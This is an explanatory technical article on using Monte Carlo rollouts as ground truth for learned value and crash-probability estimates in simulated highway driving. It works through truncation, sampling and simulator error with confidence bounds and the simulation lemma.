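# Monte Carlo rollouts as ground truth for learned value and safety estimates in simulated driving

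## How simulated drives are used to check a learned estimate

A Monte Carlo rollout is one simulated run of a decision-making system, in which the simulator generates new random events. Researchers who train driving software in simulation use rollouts to check estimates learned in the same training, such as how well the car will do or how likely it is to crash. They run the same software through the simulator many times, average the outcomes and compare the average with the learned estimate. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward.

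### State, policy, return and value

The *state* is everything the simulator needs in order to work out what can happen next: on a road, the position, speed and lane of every car, and whatever else governs their movements. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the car's action in each state. After each action the simulator produces a new state, partly at random, and a *reward*, which is a score for that one step. The *return* of a drive is the sum of its rewards, where a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards:

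G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value* of a policy at a state s, written V(s), is the expected return of drives that begin in s and follow the policy throughout. A single drive gives only one return, which is not enough to determine V(s).

The example used throughout is a car that travels among other cars on a three-lane highway and makes one decision per second. Each second earns a reward between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and a crash ends the drive and all further reward. A car that earned the full reward forever would collect 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so every return lies between 0 and 20. The example resembles the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, an open-source driving task that also has one decision per second and rewards speed and keeping right, though its default is four lanes and a 40-second limit. Rewards are never negative because, as the Farama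 Foundation's *Rewards* page explains, negative rewards might teach a car to crash early to avoid further losses.

Failure probability is the value of a state when a crash gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and rewards are not discounted. Each drive then has a return of 1 or 0, so the expected return is the probability of a crash. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used this definition for a car in the racing simulator TORCS. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) defined failure probability recursively. It is 1 in a crash state, 0 in a safe final state, and in any other state the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each is. This recursion is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the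 values of its successors. Ordinary value also obeys a Bellman equation, and *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) computes both functions with the same kind of iteration.

Without a discount, the length of the drive matters a great deal. A car with any constant risk per second will eventually crash if it drives forever, so a crash probability means little without a fixed period. In the running example, that period is the first 40 seconds.

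Both value and safety estimates need checking because a critic could estimate value very accurately and still be useless for estimating safety. A crash lowers the return, but rare crashes barely change the value. Suppose the car earns a steady 0.8 per second, which gives a return of 16. A crash after 20 seconds cuts that to about 10.3, a loss of 5.7. If such a crash happens once in a thousand drives, it lowers the value by about 0.006, which is too small for a few hundred rollouts to detect.

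### Three kinds of learned number

A *critic* is a learned function that gives a point prediction of value or failure probability. Training usually adjusts it so that its prediction at one state matches the reward just received plus γ times its prediction at the next state. The safety critic in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) is trained this way. Training requires only a label for whether each state is a failure, and the recursion carries that signal back to earlier states.

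A *bound on value* is a claim that the true value lies above or below some number. One way to estimate a bound is to sample many plausible versions of what is unknown, compute the quantity being bounded under each, and report a cautious quantile. Brown and Niekum (2017) did this in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the unknown was the reward function. They used demonstrations of good behaviour to sample reward functions, and for each they computed how far a policy's value fell short of the best achievable.

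A bound on failure probability usually comes from a critic trained to be pessimistic or from a function that satisfies a relaxed version of the Bellman equation. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives relaxed conditions that certify a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses a pessimistic critic and proves a bound on failures during training, but the proof does not account precisely for the neural network's approximation error early in training. This omission is a good reason to test the bound in simulation even when it comes with a theorem.

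A point prediction can be scored by its distance from the true value, but a bound needs two scores: *coverage*, the share of cases in which it lies on the correct side of the true value, and *slack*, its distance from that value. In the running example, the bound "the value is at least 0" has perfect coverage but is uninformative. Brown and Niekum measured both scores on 200 small random grid worlds, where they could compute the true value. One version of their bound held in 98% of the worlds and was two to three orders of magnitude tighter than an older theoretical bound that held in all of them. They also built a three-lane highway simulator, but they had no true reward to compare with, so they tested only whether the bound ranked three policies in the right order.

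### The check, step by step

The tester first freezes the policy, because training changes it continually. A critic may have learned from data that many earlier versions of the policy produced. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a safety critic trained on all of this data can be too pessimistic, because some of the data shows cautious actions followed by the reckless behavior of an early policy. They instead train the critic on data from policies whose riskier actions the critic itself has blocked. A tester using rollouts must likewise decide which policy the learned estimate describes, including whether that policy keeps the random exploration used in training.

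The tester then chooses the starting states, either by drawing them from the ordinary distribution of traffic or by picking particular moments, such as a slow lorry ahead with both neighbouring lanes full. Checking a critic in mid-drive means restarting the simulator repeatedly from the same moment, which not every simulator makes easy. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors know, the physics simulator MuJoCo has no native support for this, so they wrote the stored positions and velocities back by hand. In the traffic simulator that Corso and colleagues used, each surrounding car also has a hidden intention to turn or go straight, so restoring only positions and speeds would start a different drive.

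From each starting state the tester runs K rollouts of up to T steps, adds up the discounted rewards in each, and averages:

V̄(s) = (1/K) × the sum over all K drives of (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_{T−1})

If the critic scores an action as well as a state, the tester forces that action at the first step and lets the policy choose from then on. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008) define this rollout estimate in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*. For a failure probability, the average is the number of crashes divided by the number of drives.

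For a long time, nobody had a principled way to choose the number of states or the number and length of rollouts. In *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, Sajed, Chung and White (2018) found that earlier work had used anywhere from 10 rollouts per state to 5,000 rollouts from each of 5,000 states, with no guarantee for any of these choices.

The average return needs a confidence interval because another batch of drives would give a different average. Suppose 400 drives of 100 seconds each, all starting from the same state, have a mean return of 15.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 15.0 to 15.4. If the critic predicts 16.5 for that state, its prediction is too high by between 1.1 and 1.5.

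Suppose 6 of the 400 simulated drives crash within 40 seconds. The estimated crash probability is 1.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 3.2%. A learned upper bound of 0.5% fails the test, while a bound of 5% passes by a wide margin. Testing a bound of 1% requires more drives. The observed frequency exceeds that bound, but with so few crashes, this could easily be bad luck. A tester who repeats this at 100 states should expect about five of the 95% intervals to miss the true value by chance.

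Comparing across many states raises the question of how to combine the errors. If the tester compares only the critic's average prediction with the average return, overestimates in dense traffic can cancel underestimates on an empty road. Absolute errors avoid the cancellation but treat all states alike, and an error of 1 is minor where the value is 16 and enormous where a crash is imminent and the value is 0.5. Sajed and colleagues therefore propose a capped percentage error, for a prediction V̂ and a true value V:

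min(c, |V̂ − V| / (|V| + τ))

The small constant τ prevents division by nearly zero, and the cap c stops a few hopeless predictions from swamping the average.

The rollouts must use the same discount, time limit and rule for ending a drive as the learned estimate, or the comparison can be meaningless. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues describe their critic's output as a failure probability but train it with a discount. With a discount of 0.95, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 seconds counts as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The critic would look badly wrong next to a raw crash frequency of 100%, even if it had learned its target perfectly.

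### Why rollouts serve as the reference

The rollout average is used to check a learned estimate mainly because it does not depend on the learned function. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis note that it needs a simulator that returns a next state and a reward, but no representation of the value function. For drives of a given length, the average has no systematic error, so more drives bring it closer to the value for that length.

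Checks that take less computation lack one or both of these properties. Testing whether a safety critic satisfies its own Bellman equation is not enough to show that its estimates are correct. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* points out that the equation can have several solutions. In that paper's setting, a function that assigns a failure probability of 1 to every state satisfies the equation exactly. Sajed and colleagues reject training a much larger network and treating its output as the truth, because the network's form would bias the reference, possibly in favour of some of the methods under comparison, and the size of that bias is hard to establish.

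How often a learned policy agrees with an expert is not a reliable measure of how well it performs. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a toy game in which the player must cross ice without falling into a hole. A policy that copies the expert everywhere except in one state, where it steps into a hole, has almost perfect accuracy but may play terribly. Frozen Lake is small enough for exact methods, which put the optimal expected reward at 0.827. Fewer than 100 simulated games gave a good approximation of the real expected reward. Exact calculation is rarely possible for highway traffic, so the average over simulated drives is used instead.

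An independent check of a learned estimate requires simulated drives that were not used to train it. Corso and colleagues trained their failure predictor on rollouts, which is a common and sensible method, but testing it on those same rollouts would partly measure how well it had memorized them.

### What "ground truth" is relative to

The rollout average is ground truth only for the simulator, policy, distribution of starting states and definition of failure used to compute it. If any of these changes, the ground truth changes even though the critic has not.

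In the traffic model used by Corso and colleagues, the surrounding cars follow fixed rules, and random disturbances make them deviate from them. At each 0.18-second step, each car has a 0.01 probability of a moderate slowdown and a 0.001 probability of a severe one, so a car slows moderately about once every 18 seconds. Corso and colleagues say that real driving data should determine these probabilities, and that they chose simple values because they lacked such data. Any failure probability estimated with this simulator therefore depends on those values.

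The tester also chooses the starting conditions and the definition of failure. Uesato and colleagues drew the shape of the track from a procedural generator and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. Corso and colleagues started their cars at a T-junction and counted any collision between the tested car and another vehicle. In *Highway*, leaving the road does not end the drive by default, so two testers could run the same policy in the same simulator and report different failure rates without either being wrong, depending on whether they count leaving the road as a failure.

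### Four errors between the learned number and the road

Four separate errors stand between a learned number, the rollout average and the policy's value in the world.

| Error | The difference between | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned number's own error | the learned number and the policy's true value in the simulator | better training |
| Truncation error | the value of full drives and the value of drives cut at T steps | longer drives |
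| Sampling error | the true average over cut drives and the average of the drives actually run | more drives, from more starting states |
| Simulator error | the policy's value in the simulator and its value in the world | a better simulator |

The tester sees only the gap between the learned estimate and the rollout average, which combines the estimate's own error with truncation and sampling error. The tester therefore has to make the last two small, or at least bound them, before concluding that the critic is wrong. Sampling error comes from using too few starting states and too few drives from each, as Sajed and colleagues make explicit. Both parts shrink slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number sampled.

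In the running example, truncation error is at most 20 × 0.95ᵀ, the most that rewards after step T can add to the return. For drives cut at 100 seconds, this is 0.12, which hardly affects the assessment of the critic that predicted 16.5. For drives cut at 40 seconds, it is 2.6, which is larger than the gap that the critic showed. Since no reward is negative, a cut drive can only understate the return. A learned lower bound on value that passes against cut drives would therefore pass against full ones too, but an upper bound might pass only because the drives stopped early. The truncation bound depends on discounting. For undiscounted quantities, Sajed and colleagues advise running drives to their natural end. For the crash probability in the example, that means running each drive until it crashes or reaches 40 seconds.

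Running more rollouts does not reduce simulator error. Comparing a critic trained in the simulator with an average computed in the same simulator cannot reveal this error, because both inherit it. If simulated drivers brake hard less often than real ones, both estimates will be too optimistic for real roads, but they can still agree closely. Measuring simulator error requires evidence from outside the simulator, and even a mathematical bound on it requires some measure of how much simulated traffic differs from real traffic.

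## Mathematical results on sampling error

Standard results bound both truncation error and sampling error, and these bounds can be used to calculate how long each drive should be and how many drives to run.

### The average and its standard error

Let G₁, …, Gₙ be the returns of n drives that start in the same state, and V their expected return. The estimate of V is the plain average:

Ḡ = (G₁ + … + Gₙ)/n

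The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expectation of Ḡ is nV/n, which is V. An estimate with this property is *unbiased*. One drive already gives an unbiased estimate, though a very noisy one, and further drives reduce only the noise. If a single return has standard deviation σ and the drives are independent, their variances add up to nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

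Var(Ḡ) = σ²/n

The standard error of the average return is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of returns across drives and n is the number of drives. Halving the standard error takes four times as many drives. The tester rarely knows σ and uses the standard deviation of the observed returns instead.

Simulated drives are not always independent. If the simulator starts its random number generator from the same seed every time, 400 drives may be identical copies of one drive, with an apparent standard error of zero. Successive seconds of one long drive are also dependent, since a car in dense traffic will usually still be in dense traffic a second later. *Online Bootstrap Inference For Policy Evaluation In Reinforcement Learning* (Ramprasad, Li and colleagues, 2022) covers this harder case, in which a program learns values from a single stream of dependent observations. Its confidence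 intervals are valid only in the limit of a long stream. A tester who can restart the simulator with fresh random numbers can collect independent drives instead.

### How long each drive must be

Let Rmax be the largest reward for one step. After a cut at step T, the missing rewards add up to at most Rmaxγᵀ + Rmaxγᵀ⁺¹ + …, a geometric series with the sum

truncation error ≤ Rmax × γᵀ/(1 − γ)

In the running example, the bound on truncation error, 20 × 0.95ᵀ, first falls below 0.1 at T = 104. The bound shrinks geometrically, so adding 14 seconds to each drive halves it, and adding 45 divides it by ten. Halving the sampling error requires four times as many drives, so it makes sense to lengthen the drives first, until truncation hardly matters. The required length depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound takes 688 steps to fall below 0.1.

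### How many drives an estimate of value needs

Suppose the tester wants the average return to lie within 0.5 of the true value with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer from the range of the returns alone. For independent returns between a and b, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²). Setting this equal to δ, the chance of failure that the tester accepts, and solving for n gives

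n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* states this result for the expected reward of a policy. With returns between 0 and 20, it requires 2,952 drives.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent returns is roughly normally distributed, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. If the returns have a standard deviation of 3 and the tester wants a margin of error of 0.5 at this confidence level, the tester needs (1.96 × 3/0.5)² drives, which rounds up to 139.

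Most of this 21-fold gap comes from the variance. Returns between 0 and 20 can have a standard deviation as high as 10, when half are 0 and half are 20, and Hoeffding's inequality must also hold in that case. The normal formula would give 1,537 drives with a standard deviation of 10, 11 times as many as with a standard deviation of 3. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the proof, which replaces the tail of the distribution with an exponential bound. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) point out in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* that such bounds lack a factor present in the normal tail, and that the loss grows with the distance from the mean.

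A bound that uses the variance can close part of the gap without relying on a normal distribution. If the tester knew the true variance, Bennett's inequality would apply, and 358 drives would be enough. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the observed variance s² instead. Rescaled to a range R and applied to both sides of the average, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

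|Ḡ − V| ≤ √(2s² ln(4/δ)/n) + 7R ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The first term behaves like a standard error. The second term contains the whole range but shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it matters less as the number of drives grows. With an observed standard deviation of 3, this empirical Bernstein bound requires 960 drives.

| Method | What it relies on | Drives for an error of 0.5 | Drives for an error of 0.1 |
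|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | standard deviation of 3, near-normal average | 139 | 3,458 |
| Bennett | range, known standard deviation of 3 | 358 | 7,124 |
| Empirical Bernstein | range, observed standard deviation of 3 | 960 | 11,618 |
| Hoeffding | range only | 2,952 | 73,778 |

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the loss from estimating the variance as relatively small, which is reasonable for large samples. At an error of 0.5, however, estimating the variance nearly triples the number of drives, because the constant multiplying the range rises from 1/3 to 7/3 and the range here is almost seven times the standard deviation. For a very rough estimate, with an error of 3, the empirical Bernstein bound requires 99 drives, more than the 82 required by Hoeffding's bound.

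The normal approximation is often good enough, but it can fail badly when rare events matter. Suppose 99% of drives have a return of exactly 16 and the other 1% have a return of zero, so the value is 15.84. About a quarter of all batches of 139 drives would contain only returns of 16. For such a batch, the observed standard deviation would be zero, and the "95%" interval would shrink to the single number 16, which excludes the true value. The empirical Bernstein interval for the same batch would still extend 1.5 to either side because of its range term.

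Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues found this weakness in many of the programs that estimate probabilities and rewards by random simulation (*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, 2024). They call a method sound only if its intervals cover the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. Intervals based on the central limit theorem fail this test. For expected rewards with a known range, they recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the whole observed distribution of returns and the true one. To get an upper limit on the value, the tester treats a small share of the drives, those with the lowest returns, as if they had earned the maximum, and recalculates the average. With 2,952 drives, that share is 2.5%. This raises the average by at most 2.5% of the range of 20, or 0.5, the same margin that Hoeffding's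 inequality gives, and by less if any of those drives earned more than the minimum.

All these methods except the normal approximation need a known range. Discounting provides one, as Budde and colleagues note. In the running example, undiscounted rewards over a fixed 40 seconds would have a range of 0 to 40. Without a discount or a time limit, there may be no usable range, and then no method can guarantee an interval for the mean of an arbitrary distribution.

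### Counting crashes

Crashes are simpler in one respect. Each drive counts as 1 or 0, so the number of crashes in n independent drives follows a binomial distribution, and the tester can compute an interval from it directly. The Clopper-Pearson interval does this. After x crashes, its upper limit is the crash probability at which x or fewer crashes would have a probability of only δ/2, and its lower limit is the one at which x or more would. In terms of the beta distribution, with B(q; a, b) for its q-quantile, the interval is

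[B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1), B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)]

When there are no crashes, the lower limit is 0. For 6 crashes in 400 drives, the interval runs from 0.55% to 3.2%. The Wilson score interval, a common approximation, has a slightly higher lower limit of 0.69%. Budde and colleagues classify it as unsound, though the difference is small here.

The simplest textbook 95% interval for a crash probability is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the crash rate observed in n simulated drives. When crashes are rare, it can contain the true probability far less than 95% of the time, because it has zero width if no crashes are observed. If the true crash probability is 1 in 1,000, about 67% of batches of 400 drives contain no crash, so the interval contains the true probability at most 33% of the time.

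A batch of drives without a crash still gives an upper limit on the crash probability p. The chance of n crash-free drives is (1 − p)ⁿ, which at p = 0.001 falls to 5% or less once n reaches 2,995. A tester who sees 2,995 crash-free drives can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, the limit after n crash-free drives is about 3/n. This one-sided limit suits a learned upper bound on crash probability, because the bound fails only if it is too low. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts half of its error probability on each side, so it needs 3,688 crash-free drives to give the same limit.

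Even cars that satisfy the claim often fail the test. A car that crashes once in 2,000 drives is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 drives without a crash. A car with a tenth of the maximum allowed crash rate still fails about one time in four.

Estimating a small crash probability takes far more drives than bounding it. One drive has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the crash rate, as a fraction of p, is

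√((1 − p)/(np))

Estimating a crash probability of p = 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% takes n = 99,900 drives, or about 100,000. At 40 seconds each, that is over 1,100 hours of simulated traffic. Such a batch contains about 100 crashes. For rare crashes, the relative standard error is close to one over the square root of the number of crashes. Plain Monte Carlo cannot avoid this limit, so testers use importance sampling for rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality is too loose to be useful at this scale. It would require 46 million drives to guarantee an error below 0.0002 at 95% confidence, while the normal approximation gives roughly that precision with 100,000.

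A test planned in advance to allow one crash needs 4,742 drives to support the same claim as 2,995 drives without a crash. If the tester instead plans 2,995 drives and extends the test to 4,742 only when exactly one ends in a crash, the car has two chances to pass. This raises the probability that a car with a crash probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass from 5% to 7.6%.

A confidence interval can also lose its guaranteed coverage when a tester recomputes it after every drive and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this happens even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the interval's width depends on the crash rate observed so far. A run that happens to have few crashes produces a narrow interval and ends the test. One sound alternative is to allot part of the allowed error probability to a rough estimate from a first batch, then use that estimate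 to fix the size of a second batch.

### Many starting states, many drives from each

So far all drives have started from one state. To estimate the policy's average value over traffic in general, the tester draws m starting states and runs K drives from each. Two kinds of variation now enter. The value itself differs between starting states, with variance σ_B², and returns from the same state differ from one another, with variance σ_W². The average over one state's K drives therefore has variance σ_B² + σ_W²/K. Averaging over m independent states divides this by m:

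Var = σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mK)

The first term depends only on the number of starting states, so repeating drives from the same states doesn't reduce it. The second term depends only on the total number of drives, mK.

With a between-state variance of 9, a within-state variance of 4 and a budget of 1,000 drives, one drive from each of 1,000 states gives a standard error of √(0.009 + 0.004), or 0.11. Twenty drives from each of 50 states give √(0.18 + 0.004), or 0.43. A tester who treated the second set as 1,000 independent drives would report a standard error nearly four times too small. Averaging the drives from each state first, then computing the standard error from the 50 state averages, corrects this. A fixed set of routes has no between-state sampling error because the result applies only to those routes.

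Repeated drives from one state can still make sense when setting up a new starting state takes much more compute than a drive. If it takes C times as much, the best number of drives per state is √(Cσ_W²/σ_B²). With the variances above and C = 9, that number is 2.

Comparing a critic with a single return from each state would make even a perfect critic look poor, because each return differs from the state's value by random noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the noise is normal, the perfect critic's mean absolute error would be about 1.6, or 0.36 with 20 drives per state. With K drives per state, the noise adds exactly σ_W²/K to the expected squared error, so the tester can estimate this excess and subtract it. Absolute and percentage errors have no such simple correction. A tester should spread the drives over as many states as possible to estimate the average value, but needs repeated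 drives from each state to measure the critic's error at individual states.

### Sajed, Chung and White's guarantee for critics

Sajed and colleagues worked out how many states and drives are needed for a guaranteed comparison of critics. In their method, the tester computes rollout averages for m states once, stores them, and scores any number of critics against them. Each critic's score is its capped percentage error averaged over the states, with cap c and small constant τ.

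The cap also reduces the number of states the tester needs, because rare, enormous errors would make the average harder to estimate. A cap of c = 2 treats every prediction more than 200% off as equally bad, which loses little because the exact size of a useless critic's error doesn't matter.

Suppose that at every chosen state, truncation shifts the value by at most ε(|V| + τ), and the finite number of drives adds an error of at most the same size. For q critics and a total failure probability δ, the measured score then differs from the true score by at most the sum of three terms.

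| Source of error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Scoring m states instead of all states | c√(ln(4q/δ)/(2m)) |
| Cutting the drives and running finitely many of them | 2ε |
| Dividing by the estimated value instead of the true one | c(1 − 1/(1 + ε)²) |

The limit on the error from scoring m states comes from Hoeffding's inequality for a quantity between 0 and c. Dividing the failure probability among the q critics makes the limit hold for all of them at once, and because q appears only inside a logarithm, adding critics raises the limit slowly. This argument requires that no critic has been tuned against the stored states.

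The guarantee requires many simulated drives. Suppose c = 2 and the tester wants the score to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, allowing half of that error for the choice of states. This takes 3,506 states for one critic and 9,032 for a thousand critics. The other two error terms add up to at most 2(1 + c)ε, so ε must be about 0.008. (The published pseudocode sets ε twice as high, which by the paper's formula guarantees accuracy only to within 0.15.) For a state with a value of 16, a standard deviation of 2 and τ = 1, the average return must then be within 0.14 of the truth, and this must hold at all 3,506 states simultaneously. Even the optimistic normal formula gives about 4,000 drives per state, or 14 million in total.

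Sajed and colleagues do not fix the number of drives in advance. They adapted an existing stopping rule, EBGStop, which runs drives from a state until an empirical Bernstein interval is narrow enough. After each return the program updates the average and the observed variance and recomputes the interval. It keeps the highest lower limit L and the lowest upper limit U found so far for the size of the value, and stops when

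(1 + ε)L + 2ετ ≥ (1 − ε)U

The program then reports a weighted average of the two limits. If the value is close to zero, a percentage target may never be met, so the program also stops once the half-width of the interval is at most ετ. The paper adds this condition to EBGStop. The rule divides the failure probability over all the checks so that it stays valid under repeated checking. It checks only when the number of drives has grown by about 10% since the last check, because dividing the probability over fewer checks widens the interval less.

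The rule was tested on two small benchmark tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the policy added energy to the swing but chose 60% of its actions at random. In Puddle World, an agent crosses a square containing puddles that carry a penalty, and the policy was entirely random. The largest possible value was set at 100 for Mountain Car and 8,000 for Puddle World. The tests used 100 states drawn uniformly from each task, with relative errors of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01.

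Reducing the allowed error from 0.05 to 0.01 raised the number of returns per state from about 1,000 to 10,000 in Mountain Car and from about 100,000 to a million in Puddle World. Changing the failure probability had much less effect, and a few states needed far more returns than the rest. The tenfold increase fits the formula without any exponential growth, although Sajed and colleagues call it exponential. Ignoring logarithms, making the error five times smaller multiplies the formula's range term by 5 and its variance term by 25.

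To find out how many of those drives were necessary, they generated 10 million returns for each state and repeatedly drew small sets from them to measure how much the averages scattered. They then ran the same stopping rule with intervals based on this scatter. EBGStop typically used 10 to 100 times more drives than this benchmark. The benchmark is no use as a method, since it starts from 10 million returns, but it shows how conservative the guarantee is. The guarantee is conservative partly because the range term contains the largest possible value (8,000 in Puddle World), even if almost no drive comes near it.

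For testers who do not need errors as percentages, the paper's appendix gives similar limits for capped absolute and squared errors, which require only a fixed number of drives chosen in advance. The paper leaves open how to choose the states. Uniform sampling is easy but may select situations that never arise under the policy. Another option is to run the policy for a while before recording states, but it is unclear how long that should be.

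### Stopping at any time

Later work has made stopping rules more efficient, mainly by using *confidence sequences*. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each drive, and the probability that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval carries its guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the tester can check the results after every drive and stop for any reason without losing the guarantee.

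Kuchibhotla and Zheng built a confidence sequence from a sharper inequality by Bentkus and used it in the original form of EBGStop's stopping rule. They tested it by estimating the mean of random numbers between 0 and 1 with a relative error of 10%. In five cases with different variances, their method needed 66% to 86% of the samples that the next-best method used. This saving is small compared with the 10- to 100-fold excess that Sajed and colleagues measured. The new intervals are still conservative. In 1,000 repetitions with 20,000 samples each, they missed the true mean at some point in 0.1% of repetitions, where 5% was allowed.

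Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences from imaginary betting games. Each candidate value of the mean has its own game, which is fair if the candidate is correct. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new observation, using only the earlier ones to choose the stake. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so the method drops any candidate for which the gambler reaches 20. The remaining candidates form the 95% confidence sequence. In the paper's simulations, these intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals, and they adapt to the variance without a separate estimate of it. None of the experiments used returns from simulated driving, so it is uncertain how much narrower the intervals would be there.

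To test the candidate "1 crash in 1,000 drives" with the betting method, the gambler bets on clean drives. Staking everything each time multiplies the money by 1/0.999 per clean drive, so it reaches 20 times the starting amount after 2,995 clean drives, the same number as in the zero-crash rule, but a single crash loses everything. A gambler who stakes half each time needs about 6,000 clean drives, but a crash only halves the money, and about 1,400 more clean drives make up for it. The tester can continue after a crash without the inflated pass rate of the two-stage test, provided the staking rule was fixed before the first drive.

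## Mathematical results on simulator error

Simulator error is the gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real world. The *simulation lemma* bounds this error when the simulator is only slightly wrong at each step.

### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures the error in one step by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a real lorry brakes hard in the next second with probability 0.003 and a simulated one with probability 0.002, and the two otherwise behave alike. The distance is then 0.001. Let e be the largest such distance, over all states, between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state under the policy. If the simulator also computes rewards exactly, then

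|V_real(s) − V_sim(s)| ≤ γ × e × Rmax/(1 − γ)²

Kearns and Singh proved the original version of the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their version limits the error in each transition probability. The error it allows shrinks with the square of the number of states, so it is of little use for a simulator with continuous positions and speeds. The total variation version does not depend on the number of states, and Lobel and Parr (2024) reproduce a short proof of that version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

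The proof starts from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state s′. The rewards are the same in both worlds and cancel, which leaves

V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = γ(E_real[V_real(s′)] − E_sim[V_real(s′)]) + γE_sim[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)]

The terms in E_real[V_real(s′)] − E_sim[V_real(s′)] are both averages of V_real. Shifting a probability of e from one next state to another changes the average by at most e times the range of V_real, whose values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ). If D is the largest gap between V_real and V_sim at any state, the remaining term is at most γD. So D ≤ γeRmax/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

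In the running example, where the largest possible error is 20, the limit is 0.38 for e = 0.001 and 3.8 for e = 0.01. Once e reaches 0.053, the limit exceeds 20, so it no longer constrains the error.

### Why the bound is so loose

A little of the looseness comes from the proof, which charges the full e at every step even for drives that have already diverged. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much probability the real and simulated drives still have in common. With exact rewards, their limit is

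Rmax/(1 − γ) − Rmax/(1 − γ(1 − e))

This gives 0.37 for e = 0.001 and 3.19 for e = 0.01. For e = 0.1 it gives 13.1, where the older formula gives a meaningless 38.

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. In a driving version of the example, the simulated car earns the full reward forever. The real car earns the same reward but has a probability e each second of crashing and earning nothing more. This risk has the same effect on the value as a heavier discount, and with e = 0.001 it lowers the value from 20 to 19.63.

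For small e, then, the looseness lies almost entirely in what the lemma assumes. The error must be present in every state the car visits, always push the value in the same direction, and exchange the best possible future for the worst. An exact identity shows how much each of these matters. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, write it in a form that for exact rewards becomes

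V_real − V_sim = γ/(1 − γ) × the average of (E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)])

where the average runs over the states that the policy visits in the world, with later visits discounted. (Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, gives the name "simulation lemma" to the mirror image of this identity.)

Only errors in visited states count, so a simulator that is off by 0.01 during a tenth of the discounted driving time, and exact otherwise, can cause an error of at most 0.38 instead of 3.8. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that similarly averages the simulator's error over the states the policy visits in the simulator, but its constant is twice as large.

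The identity also replaces the full range of 20 with the difference in value between the next states that the simulator confuses, which is rarely as large as 20 after one second of driving. If the simulator confuses only next states whose simulated values lie within 2 of each other, the limit for e = 0.01 again falls from 3.8 to 0.38.

Some simulator errors don't change a policy's value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives the exact value of every policy.

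Total variation is a poor measure of error in continuous positions. If cars move without random noise and the simulator places each one a centimetre too far forward, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Dann and colleagues recommend measures such as Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the simulated and true states are. If the simulated value changes by at most L per metre and the simulator misplaces cars by w metres on average, the identity limits the error to γLw/(1 − γ). With L = 0.5 and w = 0.01, that is about 0.1. The assumption about L fails close to a collision, where a centimetre can separate a near miss from a crash.

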